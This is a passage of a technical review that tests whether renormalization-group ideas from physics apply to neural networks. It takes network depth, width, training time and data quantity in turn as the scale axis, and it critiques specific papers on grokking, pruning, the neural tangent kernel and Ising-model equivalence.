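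If the averaging account is right, the layers' own errors fade as layers accumulate. This resembles summing independent random variables more than blocking spins. Depth can mean the layer index l inside a fixed model, or the total depth L, which changes only by training a new model. The two meanings coincide in a random network, where all layers are statistically alike, but the averaging account separates them. The averaging happens as L increases, so it gives no reason to think that layer 12 of a given model holds a coarser description of the text than layer 11.

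There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that residual blocks discard information as blocking does. If f changes by less than its input does, the map from h to h + f(h) is one-to-one, so the block loses no information. Small rotations do not prove that real blocks satisfy this condition, and a one-to-one map can still shrink some differences until they no longer affect the output. But the network would then be removing those differences gradually, whereas blocking discards information outright, and the shrinking has to be measured against a stated observable.

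Depth might still work as an axis with larger steps. Liu and colleagues note that layers could form functional groups, with averaging inside each group and a change of description between groups. They repeated an earlier experiment with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". After corrupting the name of the building, they restored one internal vector at a time and measured how far the correct answer recovered. Two groups of layers stood out in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model: an earlier one that assembles what the model has stored about the building and a later one that extracts the city. On that reading, each coarse-graining step is a whole group of layers, and a model may contain very few of them. Two groups give only one ratio between successive values of a coupling, which is not enough to distinguish steady growth from a one-off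 change.

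## What happens if width is the scale?

Width has two advantages over depth. A layer can hold thousands of units, which leaves room for many coarse-graining steps, and the Gaussian process limit provides a known fixed point. Researchers use width in two very different ways. Some compare random networks of different widths and ask how far their outputs are from Gaussian. Others shrink a single trained network by merging its neurons or deleting its weights.

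### Doubling the width

In standard scaling, doubling the width of a random network with one hidden layer is one step of the earlier map for sums of random variables. If two independent networks of N units have outputs f₁ and f₂, putting their units side by side gives a network of 2N units with output

f = (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

The variance of the output is therefore marginal and its higher cumulants are irrelevant, as before.

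Halverson and colleagues describe the same behaviour in the language of quantum field theory. They treat the output f(x) as a field and each input x as a point in space. The infinitely wide network then corresponds to a free theory, in which particles pass through one another without interacting, and finite width switches on interactions. The probability of a function f is proportional to e^(−S), and in the simplest version

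S = S_free + ∫ [u f(x)⁴ + g₆ f(x)⁶] dx.

An interaction of order r scales as 1/N^(r/2−1), so u falls as 1/N and g₆ as 1/N². This rule comes from the connected correlations, which are what remains of a correlation between several outputs after subtracting the contributions of lower-order correlations. Halverson and colleagues calculated these for four and six outputs and conjectured the pattern for higher orders.

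In their simulations of three types of random network, the connected six-output correlation fell as 1/N² in two cases and was too small to measure in the third. They then fitted u on one set of inputs and used it to predict the four-output correlations on another. For one type of network, including a single constant u reduced the mean squared error from 0.019 to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A kernel and one extra number can therefore summarize the output statistics of a random network with a very large number of weights.

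This result is well supported, but doubling the width is an odd kind of coarse-graining. Each step combines two networks into a wider one that does not reproduce the outputs of either. Doubling the width also holds the depth fixed, whereas the corrections in a plain network grow with L/N. Halverson and colleagues fix N and use a different quantity as the scale of their flow.

### A cutoff on the inputs

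The integral in S runs over all possible inputs, including ones far larger than any in the data. For ReLU networks the output grows with the size of the input, so the integral diverges. Halverson and colleagues restrict each of the d input coordinates to between −Λ and Λ. For a greyscale image, Λ would limit how black or white a pixel can be. As long as Λ is much larger than the inputs in the experiment, its exact value is arbitrary, so they require that predictions not depend on it.

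That requirement fixes the flow. For a ReLU network without additive constants, the kernel between a distant point x and a fixed input grows in proportion to |x|. The leading correction to the four-output correlation contains four such kernels, so its integral grows as Λ^(d+4). To keep the prediction unchanged, u has to fall at the same rate:

du/d log Λ = −(d + 4)u.

With two input coordinates, doubling Λ divides u by 64. The values of u measured in simulated networks with one, two and three input coordinates closely followed the predicted slopes. Because u shrinks as Λ increases, Halverson and colleagues call it irrelevant.

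The label is less informative than it seems, because the coupling u shrinks but its effect on the prediction does not. The correction to the prediction is u times the integral, and the calculation holds this product constant by design. The effect of g₆ doesn't shrink either, since g₆ falls as Λ^−(d+6) while its integral grows as Λ^(d+6). Halverson and colleagues argue that g₆ becomes negligible at large Λ because it falls faster than u, but this overlooks the faster growth of its integral. Their other reason for dropping g₆, that it is smaller than u by a factor of N, holds.

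Whether u is called "relevant" or "irrelevant" also depends on the direction in which Λ changes and on the units of the inputs. Halverson and colleagues point out that lowering Λ instead of raising it swaps the two labels. Changing the units has the same effect. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(bx) = b f(x), so measuring inputs in units b times larger multiplies u by b^(d+4), and u grows. The combination uΛ^(d+4), which measures the relative size of the correction, stays constant in both cases. Its value depends on the architecture and the width.

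Halverson and colleagues call u irrelevant but keep it, because without it the theory reduces to a Gaussian process and predicts no finite-width effects. Their rule is to keep the leading term that produces the phenomenon of interest. They compare it to the colour of the sky. The simplest interaction between light and neutral particles is irrelevant, but it explains why air scatters blue light more strongly than red. Setting u to zero causes an error of order 1/N. This is milder than in a five-dimensional magnet, where the quartic term is dangerously irrelevant and setting it to zero gives the wrong exponent.

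None of these networks had been trained, so their average output is zero at every input. Halverson and colleagues describe supervised learning as learning the average output of the trained networks. The mean is the one relevant variable in the central limit theorem, but that does not establish that whatever a network learns is relevant along width. The theorem's growth factor assumes independent terms, and training makes the weights depend on one another.

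### Coarsening the data

Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary (2022) also criticize the input cutoff Λ, though they otherwise adopt the field-theory picture. *Non-perturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence* points out that Λ limits the volume of the input space, which makes it a cutoff at the coarse end of the axis (the IR), whereas renormalization normally moves a cutoff at the fine end (the UV). The paper instead uses the resolution of the data, the smallest difference between two inputs that the computer can record. Each step makes the grid of recordable inputs coarser and averages over the waves that are too short for the new grid, so it removes identifiable detail, which a change in Λ does not.

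The method uses an equation that does not require the couplings to be small, so it could in principle apply to narrow networks that are far from Gaussian. It has to work backwards from the kernel to an unknown fine-scale theory, whereas a physicist usually knows the fine-scale theory and calculates its large-scale consequences. For these networks, the kernel gives the exact correlation between two outputs at any width, including the effects of all interactions. Many fine-scale theories are compatible with the same measurements, so the calculation can only identify a class of them.

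Erbin and colleagues also propose a second flow, in which the data resolution stays fixed and the standard deviation σ of the random weights changes. In the networks they study, the similarity between two inputs fades over a distance of about √(d/2)/σ, so doubling σ halves that distance. They regard networks with different σ as points on one trajectory, so one could predict the couplings at one σ from measurements at another. But changing σ, which they compare to turning a thermostat, adjusts a control parameter and so produces a different network rather than a coarser description of the same one.

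Their remarks on locality raise a more basic problem. The term u f(x)⁴ multiplies four values of the field at the same input. Physicists have good evidence that fields interact at a point, but for data this is an extra assumption. The general quartic interaction has a coupling u(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) that can link outputs at four distant inputs, and the usual dimensional analysis does not reliably apply to such terms. The input coordinates also may not be interchangeable. If an input lists a person's age and income, rotating one into the other is meaningless, although the usual field theories treat this rotation as a symmetry. Erbin and colleagues suggest theories in which each coordinate keeps its own role.

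The local term fits well for the networks tested so far, and Erbin and colleagues use it in their calculations. Their numerical results are preliminary and again concern untrained networks with one hidden layer. In both papers, the width determines how strong the interactions are, while the flow runs along a property of the inputs or the weights.

### Merging neurons

A more literal approach is to coarse-grain the neurons themselves. This is difficult because blocking merges neighbours, and hidden neurons have no positions, since reordering them together with their weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

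Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, construct an ordering from the loss. They study grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and its test accuracy jumps much later. Their networks have 500 hidden neurons and learn to add two numbers modulo 97 from half of all possible pairs. In 30 runs, test accuracy reached 99% between epochs 170 and 182, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. On average, it rose fastest at epoch 145. The coarse-graining has four steps:

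1. Assign each neuron i a "spin" sᵢ, the sum of the squares of its incoming and outgoing weights.
2. Define the coupling Jᵢⱼ between two neurons as the second derivative of the training loss with respect to sᵢ and sⱼ. It is large when the two neurons respond to the same examples and have similar output weights.
3. Place the neurons on a line so that strongly coupled ones tend to be close together.
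4. Merge adjacent pairs, which turns 500 neurons into 250 blocks. The spin of a block is the mean of its two spins, and the coupling between two blocks is the sum of the four couplings between their neurons.

The ordering produces some locality. Neurons closest to each other on the line are on average 2.1 times as strongly coupled as those farthest apart, while under a random ordering, coupling does not decline with distance.

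Chen and colleagues then summarize the couplings with two numbers, the average strength K₁ between nearest neighbours and K₂ between second neighbours. They measure both before and after merging, at 13 epochs and five strengths of weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. To these 65 cases they fit the linear map

K′ = c + TK,

where K is the pair (K₁, K₂), T is a 2 × 2 matrix and c is a constant pair. The eigenvalues of T are 1.57 and −1.62. Both are larger than 1 in absolute value, so Chen and colleagues report two relevant directions and associate them with weight decay and training time. The corresponding exponents are 0.65 and 0.69. Standard formulas turn these into five critical exponents, which agree to within 10% with separate fits to the training curves.

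### What one merging step can establish

The fitted map describes how differences between these particular networks change when neurons are merged once. Relevance also requires a fixed point, and Chen and colleagues do not report one. Because a negative eigenvalue would make the coupling flip sign at every step, they use the eigenvalue's square, which corresponds to two steps. They calculate it from the fitted value, without merging the 250 blocks again.

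Without a fixed point, the choice of rescaling is open, and it can reverse the result. Chen and colleagues define a block's spin as the mean of two spins. If they had used the sum, merging would preserve the total squared weight, which is the quantity they use to track the transition. The same definition of a coupling would then divide every merged coupling by four, and the eigenvalues would be 0.39 and −0.40, so both directions would be irrelevant. The measurements give no reason to prefer either convention.

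The fit relies on little data. Chen and colleagues weight the 65 cases by their distance from epoch 145 and a weight decay of 15, and the weights fall off so quickly that nine cases account for more than 99% of the total. The central case alone accounts for almost two-thirds. The fit must determine three numbers for each of K₁′ and K₂′, and its condition number of 208 suggests that the data barely separate the effects of K₁ and K₂. Chen and colleagues give no error bars for the eigenvalues. The eigenvalues are also nearly equal in magnitude because the diagonal entries of T almost cancel, so the five critical exponents depend on little more than one number.

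This weakens the agreement with the training curves but doesn't fully explain it. Three of the direct exponents come from fits over different ranges of epochs, one of which starts 35 epochs after the transition. The exponent for system size comes from varying the modulus of the addition task while holding the number of neurons at 500, so it doesn't test width. A more direct test would merge 500 neurons into 250, then 125, and check whether the same growth factors recur. Repeating this with 1,000 or 2,000 neurons would show whether the growth factors depend on the starting width. Another useful check is whether the merged description still predicts test accuracy, since 250 blocks and their couplings do not form a working network.

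### Pruning as renormalization

Pruning deletes parts of a network while keeping it functional, so it avoids that last problem. The usual method, iterative magnitude pruning, is to train a network, delete its smallest weights, retrain the rest (often after resetting them to earlier values), and repeat. It became popular because of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which proposes that large networks contain sparse subnetworks, called winning tickets, that can match the full network's performance when trained alone. Pruning removes connections but not necessarily whole neurons, so it is only loosely a form of narrowing.

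In *Universality of Winning Tickets*, Redman, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue that this procedure is a renormalization scheme. They treat unit activations as spins, weights as couplings and the loss as the energy. One round of deletion and retraining is a map on the weights, and its eigenvalues determine which directions are relevant. Intuitively, training mostly moves the weights within a small set of directions, so deleting weights inside this set should change the solution the network finds, while deleting others should make little difference.

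The formal argument is weaker than the analogy. Redman and colleagues check that pruning has three properties that textbooks require of a blocking rule: the rule's weights are never negative, they sum to one over the coarse states, and the rule respects the system's symmetry. But any rule that assigns exactly one new state to each old state satisfies the first two. As with the Boltzmann machine mapping, meeting the formal conditions does not guarantee that the coarse description keeps the important features.

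Pruning also seems to violate the requirement that several small blocking steps give the same result as one large step, because several moderate rounds of pruning produce better tickets than one large cut. Redman and colleagues compare this to computer simulations of spins, where small blocking steps also work best in practice. In the simulations, however, the step size affects the accuracy of an estimate, while in pruning it affects which network is left.

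This could make it possible to predict when winning tickets transfer. A ticket found on one task often works on a related task, and researchers currently test each pair to find out which tasks are related. Redman and colleagues propose that tickets should transfer between two models with the same relevant directions, so measuring those directions could replace many of the tests. They note that tickets might also transfer between models with different relevant directions.

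Their evidence comes from existing transfer experiments. When tickets transferred between versions of ResNet-50, an image classifier, those versions also changed in similar ways during pruning. For BERT, an early language model, the flow barely moved, which they interpret as a sign that the model is close to a fixed point. That alone does not reveal any growth rates, because measuring them requires a departure from the fixed point. They also found that sensitivity to pruning varies less across the blocks of small ResNets than across those of large ones. This fits an earlier finding that tickets from small ResNets transfer less well to large ones.

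In each of these cases the transfer result was known before the analysis. Later work extended the approach to other kinds of network. For example, *Transferability of Winning Lottery Tickets in Neural Network Differential Equation Solvers* (2023) proposes reusing tickets across physical systems, which could save training time. The most convincing evidence would be a correct prediction, from the flow alone, of which tickets will transfer between tasks nobody has yet compared.

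Retraining complicates any use of pruning to study learned objectives. Each round exposes the network to the training data again, so a behaviour still present after ten rounds might have persisted throughout, or the network might have relearned it each time. Only persistence would show that the behaviour is robust to removing detail.

### The infinite-width limit is a choice

All the Gaussian results above use the factor 1/√N. A different factor leads to a different limit, as it did for sums of random variables.

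The choice of how to scale the output with width matters most during training. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of N units and output N^(−a) Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x), where vⱼ and wⱼ start as random numbers of order 1. A training step moves each wⱼ by an amount proportional to the learning rate times N^(−a). With a = 1/2 and a fixed learning rate η, each hidden unit moves by about 1/√N. The output sums over N units with a factor of 1/√N, so these small movements add up to a change of order 1. With a = 1 and a learning rate of ηN, each hidden unit moves by an amount of order 1, and so does the output.

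| | Factor 1/√N, learning rate η | Factor 1/N, learning rate ηN |
|---|---|---|
| Random output before training | order 1 | order 1/√N |
| Movement of each hidden unit per step | order 1/√N | order 1 |
| Change in output per step | order 1 | order 1 |
| Infinite-width limit before training | Gaussian process | zero output |
| Kernel during training, at infinite width | constant | changes |

The left column shows the limit with a constant neural tangent kernel, where the network fits its data without changing what its hidden units respond to. The right column shows the feature-learning limit, where the hidden units change what they respond to during training. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out the scaling that produces this limit in deep networks.

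The choice of scaling changes which variables are relevant. In the left column, doubling the width divides the movement of a hidden unit by √2, so the movement is irrelevant, with exponent −1/2. In the right column it is marginal. Before training, the departure from Gaussian statistics, measured by the fourth cumulant divided by the square of the variance, falls as 1/N in both columns.

This fits the view of Greenspan and colleagues that width is a control parameter, one of several settings that determine whether the kernel stays nearly constant or the network learns features. It also means that a single network has no unique limit as width grows. With suitable starting weights and learning rates, the same network of 1,000 units belongs to both families, which diverge only as width increases. An objective that depends on features formed during training would fade with width in the family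 with a nearly constant kernel but could persist in the other.

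## What happens if training time is the scale?

Training determines whether a network's hidden units change what they respond to, so training time is a natural axis for following a learned objective. Checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training, also come already ordered in time. Researchers have connected training time with renormalization in three ways. Some treat training as adding detail, so coarse-graining means going back to an earlier checkpoint. Others merge many small training steps into one larger step. The third connection is a claimed proof that training a network is equivalent to renormalizing a chain of spins.

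### Early training as the coarse end

For a network with a constant kernel, a short calculation shows that training adds detail in a definite order. Write ε(x) for the error at input x, the difference between the output f(x) and the target. Under gradient flow, the idealization in which training steps are very small, each parameter θᵢ moves in proportion to its effect on the squared error:

dθᵢ/dt = −η ∫ ε(x′) (∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ) p(x′) dx′.

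The output at x changes by ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ times this rate, summed over all parameters. The products of derivatives add up to the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = Σᵢ (∂f(x)/∂θᵢ)(∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ), so

dε(x)/dt = −η ∫ K(x, x′) ε(x′) p(x′) dx′.

If K stays constant, so do its modes, and one can write the error as a sum of modes with coefficients εₖ. The kernel only multiplies mode k by λₖ, so each coefficient evolves on its own:

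dεₖ/dt = −ηλₖεₖ, and therefore εₖ(t) = εₖ(0) e^(−ηλₖt).

*Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) derives the same equation for linear models with unlimited data. The error in a mode halves every log 2/(ηλₖ) steps. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, that is about 7 steps for λₖ = 1 and about 693 for λₖ = 0.01. The table shows how much of the initial error remains at this learning rate.

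| Steps | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50% | 93% | 99% |
| 70 | 0.1% | 50% | 93% |
| 700 | 0% | 0.1% | 50% |

After t steps, the network has learned the modes with eigenvalues well above 1/(ηt) and has hardly started on those well below it. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats training time as a spectral cutoff. Going back to an earlier checkpoint raises the cutoff and removes detail from the learned function, so late training is the fine-detail end of the axis (the UV) and early training is the coarse end (the IR). The direction reverses for the remaining error, because training removes the large-eigenvalue modes from the error first.

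Rescaling the time by a factor of ten moves each row of the table one column to the right, because the error depends only on λₖt. If the eigenvalues follow a power law, λₖ ∝ k^(−α), doubling the time always multiplies the number of learned modes by the same factor, 2^(1/α), as one would want from a renormalization flow.

The cutoff is gradual, however. A mode whose eigenvalue is a tenth of the cutoff has already lost 10% of its error. If the network starts with zero output and its kernel is known, one can calculate the earlier function exactly from the later one by multiplying each coefficient by a known number. Going back in time therefore blurs fine detail, which only noise or limited precision makes unrecoverable. An eigenvalue sets only how fast its mode is learned. *Fast Training of Sinusoidal Neural Fields via Scaling Initialization* (2024) points out that how fast the total error falls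 also depends on how much of it lies along modes with large eigenvalues.

The gradual cutoff matters less when the eigenvalues have a gap. Urfin and colleagues found such a gap in diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. These models first learn to produce new images and only much later start to reproduce their training images. During training, a model sees each of P images, with d dimensions each, under m different noise patterns. One group of eigenvalues is proportional to Pm/d and a second group to m. A mode with eigenvalue λ takes a time proportional to Pm/(dλ) to learn, so the learning time does not grow with P for the first group but is proportional to P/d for the second. Modes in the first group have large eigenvalues and carry global features of the images, while those in the second have small eigenvalues and carry the noise patterns of individual samples.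 With P/d = 100, memorization should take roughly a hundred times as long as learning the global features.

This calculation assumes a fixed kernel, many more images than dimensions, and images with a simple statistical structure. Urfin and colleagues also tested the idea on photographs of faces. Keeping only the largest eigenvalues shifted a fixed-kernel model from memorizing towards generalizing. A penalty on the small-eigenvalue part suppressed memorization in U-Nets, a standard type of denoising network, even though their kernels change during training. A checkpoint from inside the gap is therefore a usefully coarser description, because it keeps the general features of the images and drops the individual samples. Greenspan and colleagues also use diffusion models as an example of renormalization, but their scale is the noise level of the image, not training time.

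### Deep linear networks learn in steps

When a network has several trainable layers, its kernel usually changes during training, and the smooth exponential decay can turn into a sudden step. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) shows this for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function. Such a network multiplies its input by a single overall matrix, and the target matrix splits into independent input–output patterns, each with a strength s called its singular value.

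Take two layers, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and a small initial strength a₀ for each pattern. If both layers contribute equally, each has a weight of √a along the pattern, and their product is the learned strength a. Gradient flow moves each weight at the rate η√a(s − a), so

da/dt = 2ηa(s − a).

Progress is slow at first because a is small. It speeds up in the middle and slows again as a approaches s. With η = 0.1, s = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, the network reaches half the target strength after about 35 steps, and the climb from 10% to 90% takes 22 steps. A pattern with s = 0.1 reaches its halfway point after about 230 steps. Smaller starting weights lengthen the initial plateau but don't slow the climb. With a₀ = 0.000001, the stronger pattern reaches its halfway point at step 69, and its climb still takes 22 steps.

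The network still learns strong patterns first, as with a fixed kernel, but the timing now depends on the starting weights as well as on the data. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) notes that experiments have found the same order in deep nonlinear networks.

The level of detail a network has learned after a given training time also depends on its architecture. Del Bono, Biroli and colleagues show this with a solvable model of a magnet in *The critical slowing down in training diffusion models* (2026). At the critical point, a single linear layer needs a training time proportional to the square of the lattice's side length. Two linear layers need a time proportional only to the logarithm of the side length, even though they can't represent any more functions than one layer can. Increasing the side from 10 to 100 therefore multiplies the training time by 100 with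 one layer, but only by 2 with two. If two architectures are trained for the same time, the level of detail they have learned can differ.

### Simple statistics before complex ones

Outside these solvable models, the main evidence for time as a scale is that networks tend to learn simple properties of their data first. *Position* (2026), which argues for a science of training dynamics, summarizes this evidence. Maria Refinetti and colleagues found that networks first learn differences between class means, then covariances, and only later higher cumulants. Further experiments on real data confirmed the pattern.

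This order resembles the ranking of cumulants in the central limit theorem, but the resemblance may be superficial. The theorem's ranking comes from adding independent copies of a variable, which training does not do.

*Position* distinguishes this tendency from the mode-by-mode learning above, which concerns the waves that make up the learned function. The tendency concerns which statistics of the data the function reflects. *Position* also raises the possibility that networks actually favour patterns that occur unusually often, and that frequent patterns in natural data happen to be simple. If so, training time would order patterns by how often they occur, and a simple but rare rule would appear late, when the network is supposed to be learning fine detail.

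Language models provide the largest body of measurements. An n-gram model predicts a word from the n − 1 words before it, so a unigram model uses only the word's overall frequency. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares the probabilities from 1,418 model checkpoints with those of n-gram models for n from 1 to 5. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and used transformer, Mamba or RWKV architectures. In all of them, the correlation with unigrams peaked first during training, followed by the correlations with successively longer n-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell.

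Here the coarse-graining step is easy to identify. It averages over the most distant context word, which turns a trigram model into a bigram model and a bigram model into unigram frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, connects this with the work on cumulants by explaining that n-gram frequencies are equivalent to moments of the vectors a language model uses to represent its tokens.

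Michaelov and colleagues also trained three architectures in parallel on the same text. From step 80 onwards, the word probabilities of any two models had a correlation of at least 0.93. This agreement could be a sign of universality, or it could come from the data alone, since the models were learning to predict the same words from the same text. The measurements also stop at five words. Goal-directed behaviour presumably depends on much longer contexts, so the orderly progression from one n to the next is little evidence of when an objective forms.

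### Merging training steps

A different approach keeps the final network and coarsens the path that leads to it. Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, treat training as a lattice in time whose spacing is the learning rate η. One training step is

θ → θ − ηU(θ),

where U is usually the gradient of the loss. They look for a modified rule U₁ that reaches the same point in two steps of size η/2. The second half-step starts from a slightly different place than the first, which shifts the result by (η²/4)JU, where J is the matrix of derivatives of U. Cancelling this shift requires

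U₁ = U + (η/4)JU = U + ∇(η‖U‖²/8).

The second form holds if J is symmetric, as it is when U is a gradient. Halving the step again adds a correction half as large, and the series η/8 + η/16 + η/32 + … sums to η/4. To leading order, ordinary gradient descent on a loss 𝓛 therefore follows the smooth path of steepest descent on

𝓛 + (η/4)‖∇𝓛‖².

A one-parameter example shows how closely smooth descent on the corrected loss matches actual training. For the loss θ²/2 and η = 0.1, one training step multiplies θ by 0.9. Smooth descent multiplies it by 0.9048 on the original loss and by 0.9003 on the corrected loss. The extra term steers training away from places with large gradients. With full-batch training, the term is zero at every minimum of the loss, so it affects the path but cannot favour one minimum over another once training arrives there. When each step uses a random sample of the data,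 the updates are not all zero at a minimum, and the term can favour minima where the updates are small.

Ziyin and colleagues call the correction relevant because its coefficient grows when one merges steps instead of splitting them. The coefficient does roughly double each time the step size doubles, but the formula is valid only while the merged step is short. If ηλ = 0.1 in the most sharply curved direction, four doublings bring it to 1.6. The correction is then about 80% of the original gradient, which is no longer small. The calculation also identifies no fixed point at which to measure a growth rate. Greenspan and colleagues class the learning rate as a control parameter, and changing it usually produces a different network. Merging steps avoids this objection only if the merged rule reproduces the original trajectory.

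One experiment with a small transformer agrees with the predicted preference for small updates. Ziyin and colleagues trained the model to reverse sequences of 16 tokens and changed the learning rate by a factor of five. The updates fluctuated less at a higher learning rate, whereas in a linear model they fluctuated more. This supports the predicted direction of the effect, but it does not show that the term is relevant, which depends on how the term changes when steps merge.

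### When a few variables are enough

Merging training steps leaves the number of parameters unchanged. Predicting training from fewer variables requires a set of variables whose rates of change depend only on the variables in that set. The equations for such a set are called closed, and *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out when they exist.

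Their smallest example is a network with two weights, a and w, whose output u = aw should equal 2. The weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give an output of 1, but under gradient flow the output initially rises at a rate of 2 in the first network and 4.25 in the second. Knowing the output alone is therefore not enough to predict training. Adding the kernel K = a² + w² solves this problem, because

du/dt = −K(u − 2) and dK/dt = −4u(u − 2).

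These equations are closed, but they use two variables to describe two weights, so they save nothing. Closure and compression are separate requirements.

The second example achieves both. Wang and colleagues trained a network with 240 hidden ReLU units and 720 parameters on three one-dimensional inputs. They grouped the units by which inputs activate them. Within each group, five averages of products of the weights obey closed equations, so with three groups, 15 variables replaced 720 parameters. Such an exact coarse-graining is rare for a network that learns features. The predicted outputs matched direct training to about 13 decimal places, while a calculation with a frozen kernel drifted away because the real kernel changed. The equations are the same at every width N, and the deviations caused by random starting weights shrink as 1/√N.

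The five-variable closure holds only while no unit switches on or off for any training input, and the simulation covers a short stretch of training in which none does. The number of groups of active units can also grow with the data. For 100 inputs on a line, there can be up to 199 groups. At five variables each, they would need 995 variables, more than the 720 parameters they replace. Wang and colleagues do not claim a general five-variable closure for smooth activations such as GELU, which many language models use.

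The choice of observable matters even more. The 15 variables predict the outputs only on the three training inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that a smooth, exact description of the output at every possible input needs at least two variables per hidden unit, or 480 for this network. A learned objective concerns behaviour on new inputs, so describing it requires this larger number of variables unless one accepts an approximation or a narrower set of test inputs.

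The variables are also averages over hidden units, and time is only the independent variable in their equations of motion. Strictly speaking, the coarse-graining is over the network's width. Following the variables over time tests whether the coarse description can still predict the next stage of training.

### The Ising equivalence claim

Gong and Xia (2022) make the strongest claim about training time, in *Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group*. They conclude that training a deep network is equivalent to renormalizing the one-dimensional Ising model, but their proof covers a much narrower case.

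The input is a chain of n spins with coupling J. The network's output units use a sigmoid activation, which gives values between 0 and 1. Gong and Xia define an output coupling J_t at training time t by requiring

Z(J) = e^(n g(t)) · E[Σ e^(J_t Σⱼ uⱼuⱼ₊₁)].

Z(J) is the partition function of the input chain, uⱼ is the value of output unit j, the outer sum runs over all input configurations, and E averages over the randomness of training. The function g(t) plays the role of the constant produced by summing out spins. The paper proves that for a suitable g, J_t tends to zero as training continues. Renormalization also takes the chain's coupling to zero, and the paper infers the equivalence from this shared limit.

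The proof assumes that the optimal weights are all zero. A network with zero weights outputs ½ for every input, so the trained network has discarded all information about the spins, including J. It therefore extracts no large-scale features, although Gong and Xia say that their result explains how networks extract them.

The choice of g also determines the answer. Once every output is ½, the defining equation is easy to solve. For a long chain with as many outputs as inputs, it gives

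J_∞ = 4(log cosh J − g(∞)).

Gong and Xia choose a g that tends to log cosh J, which makes J_∞ zero. Setting g to zero throughout also satisfies their starting condition, but a chain with J = 1 then ends at J_∞ = 1.74. In actual renormalization, the sum over spins determines g, so nobody can adjust it to obtain a desired limit.

Even with their g, the two processes share only an endpoint. Renormalization lowers J by a fixed rule and halves the number of spins at each step. Gong and Xia derive no such rule for J_t, and the number of output units never changes. J = 0, which they call the critical point, describes independent spins, whereas a one-dimensional chain is critical only in the limit of infinite coupling. The proof also uses simulated annealing, a training method with scheduled noise. They say the proof would extend to ordinary stochastic gradient descent if someone proved a similar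 convergence result, but that would not fix the other problems.

### Plateaus and changing kernels

Training can stall and then change quickly, and the more plausible versions of time as a scale have to account for this. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues reported distinct stages in the training of small transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites evidence that language models acquire factual knowledge after a long plateau. Grokking, which Chen and colleagues studied, follows a similar pattern.

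A smooth equation can produce such behaviour, as in the deep linear network. For s = 1 and η = 0.1, the strength a grows by a factor of about 7.4 every ten steps while it is small, and stays constant once the network has learned the pattern. A researcher who measured growth only on the plateau would find a steady rate and no warning that the plateau was about to end. Greenspan and colleagues use the term crossover for a point where different features become important, which need not be a phase transition. A flow can have several crossovers, but one set of growth rates cannot then describe all of it.

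The loss can also hide the growth of a. When a rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the squared error for that pattern falls by less than 2%. Predicting when the plateau will end therefore requires measuring a itself. A rough measurement is enough, since a tenfold error in a shifts the predicted transition by only about 12 training steps. Finding the right variable is much harder in a real network, because the patterns aren't known in advance. A smooth total loss also doesn't show that each ability develops gradually, since many sudden drops at different times can add up to a smooth curve.

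If early training is the coarse end of the scale, coarse-graining runs backwards in time. A quantity that grows from near zero during training then shrinks under coarse-graining, so it is irrelevant near zero, even though it may come to dominate the trained network. Calling it relevant because it grows during training would reverse the definition, which refers to growth under coarse-graining.

Zhang (2025), in *When Does Learning Renormalize?*, looks for conditions under which time gives a regular flow even though the kernel changes. Zhang sorts the error by kernel eigenvalue λ into bands of equal width in log λ and tracks how error moves between them. The conditions are that changes in one part of the network involve only nearby parts, that the initial effects of distant parts are only weakly correlated, that the kernel's spectrum does not reorganize abruptly, and that the coupling between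 two bands depends only on the ratio of their eigenvalues. Under these conditions, error must move along the spectrum at a rate of c₀λ/t, where c₀ is a constant.

Zhang presents these conditions as sufficient but not necessary. The fourth is an idealization, like assuming that a system is exactly at a critical point, and Zhang does not expect anyone to verify it directly. The third rules out the sudden changes that might occur between stages, so the theorem could still apply within a stage, but it provides no way to continue the flow from one stage to the next.

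Feature learning creates a further problem because it can change the modes. In the two-layer linear example, the kernel eigenvalue for a pattern is 2a, which grows from 0.002 to 2 during training. The cutoff 1/(ηt) assumes a constant eigenvalue, so it no longer separates the patterns the network has learned from those it hasn't. In a general network, the modes can also mix, so the mode with the tenth-largest eigenvalue at one checkpoint may not correspond to any single mode at the next. *Fast Training of Sinusoidal Neural Fields via Scaling Initialization* recalculates the kernel at every step, which tracks the change but gives no fixed list of couplings to follow.

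The network's output on a fixed set of inputs and the overall shape of the spectrum both remain comparable between checkpoints. The output does not depend on how the modes are labelled. As for the spectrum, the two groups of eigenvalues found by Urfin and colleagues persist in U-Nets that learn features, so the gap between them can still serve as a cutoff even if individual modes on either side have changed.

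## What happens if the amount of data is the scale?

The amount of training data limits how much detail a network can learn, so a network trained on fewer examples should give a coarser description of the same target. Renormalization can use this idea in two ways. One is to discard examples and track how the model learned from the remaining ones changes. The other is to keep the dataset fixed and remove the parts of the network's output that the network has too few examples to learn.

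### Models that the data cannot tell apart

Suppose someone flips a fair coin P times to estimate θ, its probability of heads. After 100 flips, a value of 0.52 is almost as credible as 0.5, but after 10,000 flips it is very unlikely. *Bayesian Renormalization* (Berman, Klinger and Stapleton, 2023) uses how well the data can distinguish between models as the scale axis.

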